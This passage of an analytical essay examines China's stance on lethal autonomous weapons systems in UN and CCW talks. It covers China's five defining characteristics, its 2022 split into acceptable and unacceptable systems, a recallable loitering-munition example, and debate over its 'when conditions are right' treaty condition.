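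Türkiye, which also abstained, raised the objection closest to China's. Its delegate complained that the draft in several places used terms other than LAWS, the only term states had agreed on by consensus, and that it was hard to see how to proceed without shared terminology. Iran's delegate objected instead that the draft did not clearly define "lethal autonomous weapons", so adding "lethal" to every paragraph would not have satisfied him.

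The United States and six allies had used the wider term, "autonomous weapons systems", before the New York sponsors did, in draft articles they submitted to the GGE that March. But other governments have wanted to keep the word "lethal". According to a United Nations transcript of a GGE session, Israel's delegate welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the group's description of a LAWS because it reflected the subject of the talks.

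### What China means by a LAWS

China described LAWS in a paper for the GGE in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five characteristics it listed. In China's description, a LAWS is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, and kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also "evolves", meaning it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

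Some of these ideas were common at the time. According to a United Nations summary of the April 2018 discussions, delegations mentioned self-learning and a "stop button", meaning the ability to interrupt or abort an operation, as possible characteristics. China's list was unusual because it combined all of these ideas.

Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It used the same five characteristics to define an unacceptable system, and China proposed that states work towards a legal ban on systems that have all five. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, humans can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as the distinction between fighters and civilians. Each state would regulate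 acceptable systems according to its own circumstances.

China added that this classification would not hamper further work on defining LAWS. So the 2022 paper leaves open whether a LAWS must still have all five characteristics, as in 2018, or whether the unacceptable systems are only a subset of LAWS. Zhang did not resolve this in 2023 when he said that LAWS and AWS were two concepts.

The 2022 paper also explains why lethality matters to China. Much of the technology has civilian uses, and China argued that broadening the discussion would increase disagreement among states and make them less likely to achieve anything. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns, because its autonomy plays no part in killing.

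The legal argument is weaker. China said that dropping the focus on lethality would be contrary to the goal of the CCW, but the parties to the Convention have never limited themselves to lethal weapons. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which China itself offered as the model for a ban, covers weapons that blind people without killing them.

### A munition that can be recalled

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one searches for enemy armoured vehicles and selects which one to hit without human approval, but its operator can call it back. Its software does not change in flight. The table compares it with China's five characteristics.

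| China's characteristic | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries an explosive charge |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable: nobody approves the target, but the operator can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | No, the operator can recall it |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for one kind of target |
| Learns and exceeds human expectations | No |

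This munition is not a LAWS under the 2018 list. It is not unacceptable under the 2022 paper, and it would probably count as acceptable if the recall worked reliably and its operators complied with humanitarian law. If the recall failed, for example because an enemy jammed the radio link, humans could no longer suspend the munition "at any time". It would then not fit China's description of an acceptable system, but it would still lack at least two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable one. China's paper has no clear category for such weapons.

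The resolutions do not define either term, so what they cover is uncertain. On the usual rough understanding, the munition is autonomous, because nobody intervenes when it picks and attacks its target, and it is also lethal. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the Geneva talks, supports this reading. Its 18 December version characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The munition does all three, and that wording applies whether or not someone could have called it back.

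Adding "lethal" to every paragraph of the resolution would therefore make no difference to this weapon. It would exclude a much smaller group, such as autonomous systems that only jam radars. The large gap between China and the sponsors comes from the other characteristics on China's list, especially the requirement that nobody can stop the weapon. Zhang's objection is stronger if he used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as shorthand for China's whole narrow concept, because every use of the wider term would then move the discussion further from that concept. He did not say this, but it would explain why his government cared so much about the word "lethal".

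### A treaty "when the conditions are right"

In the same explanation of vote, Zhang said that China supported negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons systems "when the conditions are right", and that states first had to reach a common understanding on issues such as the definition of the characteristics of LAWS.

China's stated position was more favourable to a treaty than those of several governments that voted for the resolution. Australia's delegate told the committee that it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument and that states first had to clarify how existing humanitarian law applied. The United States took a similar position, and neither country promised to support a ban later.

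China's position has changed over the years. According to Kania, China supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS in its 2016 paper, modelled on the one on blinding lasers, but dropped that support in its April 2018 paper. Days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that the delegates stressed the ban would cover only use, which would leave states free to develop and build the weapons.

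The wording of the condition has also changed. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement calling for a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". A year later the Chinese delegation told the First Committee that it supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" and on the scope of the regulation. A working characterisation is a provisional description, so it should be easier to agree on than the definition China sought in 2023. But unlike in 2023, China did not mention a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its 2025 statement, only an instrument of some kind.

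A few weeks after that statement, China submitted a paper to the annual meeting of the CCW parties. China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, supports the GGE "in continuing its discussions" and expresses hope for substantive progress as soon as possible. It leaves out the condition and does not mention a treaty or the definition of LAWS. Much of the paper is about mine clearance and the Convention in general, so the omission does not necessarily signal a change of policy. But the parties were preparing for the 2026 review conference, so the paper was an obvious occasion to explain what China was waiting for.

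Other states said what they would accept as a basis for negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text sufficient, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later the number was above 70. China's statements from 2023 to 2025 did not explain how to tell whether its conditions had been met, and the words "such as" in Zhang's explanation left room for further issues that he had not named.

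In 2026, states came close to meeting at least part of the condition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in early September the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining LAWS. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms that the GGE's final report contains a characterisation. China at least did not block the report. If "working characterisations" meant what it appears to mean, states now have one.

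The scope of the regulation is much less settled. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version left out the design and development of the weapons and covered only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the parties then removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from their plan for an instrument at the review conference in November. China could fairly say that states still do not agree on what they would be regulating, though it could also have fairly said in September that the main obstacle was gone.

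### Scope first, or freedom to build

China says states cannot write a law until they know what it applies to, a view it has long held. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the 2016 review conference called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing everything else. Türkiye agreed in 2023, arguing that a treaty without an agreed definition would not serve its purpose and might be open to abuse, and that a working definition would make the other questions easier to settle.

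This argument has some merit. If a treaty banned "autonomous weapons" without defining them, one government might think it covered missile defences that navies have used for decades, while another might think it covered no existing weapon. But it is hard to settle the definition before the rules. A government may accept a wide definition if the rules are mild but insist on a narrow one if the weapons are to be banned, so it needs to know roughly what the rules will be before it can agree on the definition. The GGE has worked on both together. Requiring the definition first gives any reluctant party a chance to stop before the rules are negotiated.

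Critics think China favours this definition because it is so narrow. Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, argued in 2018 that a ban based on the five characteristics could be largely symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything outside it. The ban would not cover any weapon that had limited human involvement, could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or could be shut down. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, narrows the ban further. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so China would mostly be giving up weapons that no army could lawfully use and few commanders would want.

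Kania supports this with two pieces of evidence about the Chinese military. On the day the delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms. A 2011 Chinese military dictionary also defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition is far broader than the diplomats' and would include the recallable munition.

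This is good evidence that China was working on weapons that its proposed ban would not touch, but weaker evidence about why its diplomats proposed that ban. Kania suggests that China might be deliberately ambiguous to keep its options open, or might want to put pressure on the United States, but these are inferences, and she words them as possibilities. Her article also predates the first of the three resolutions by five years. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI* also infers a motive, from China's 2021 paper on military AI, which is that Beijing wants to look like a responsible international player. A government could want that and also sincerely believe that definitions should be settled first.

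Kania herself thought the Chinese military unlikely to unleash fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders prize central control and do not trust even human subordinates with much freedom. If so, the insistence on being able to stop a weapon may reflect a real worry among Chinese officers, which complicates the critical reading. Chinese delegates seem to take a similar view. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post quoting an article in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, reports that the definition sets a very high threshold but that the delegates whom the researchers interviewed did not consider it narrow.

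China's conduct in the GGE is also some evidence against the idea that it will accept only its own five characteristics. The December 2025 draft records that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its formulations, including the much wider characterisation of a LAWS. Although the draft also says that nothing is agreed until everything is, a government determined to protect the narrow definition could have objected then or in September 2026.

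China's behaviour now that a characterisation exists would best show which of the two readings is right. The November 2026 conference was the first real test, but the decisive bargaining took place in private. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the result and does not mention China. This could mean that China supported negotiations, or only that it had no need to oppose them while others were doing so.
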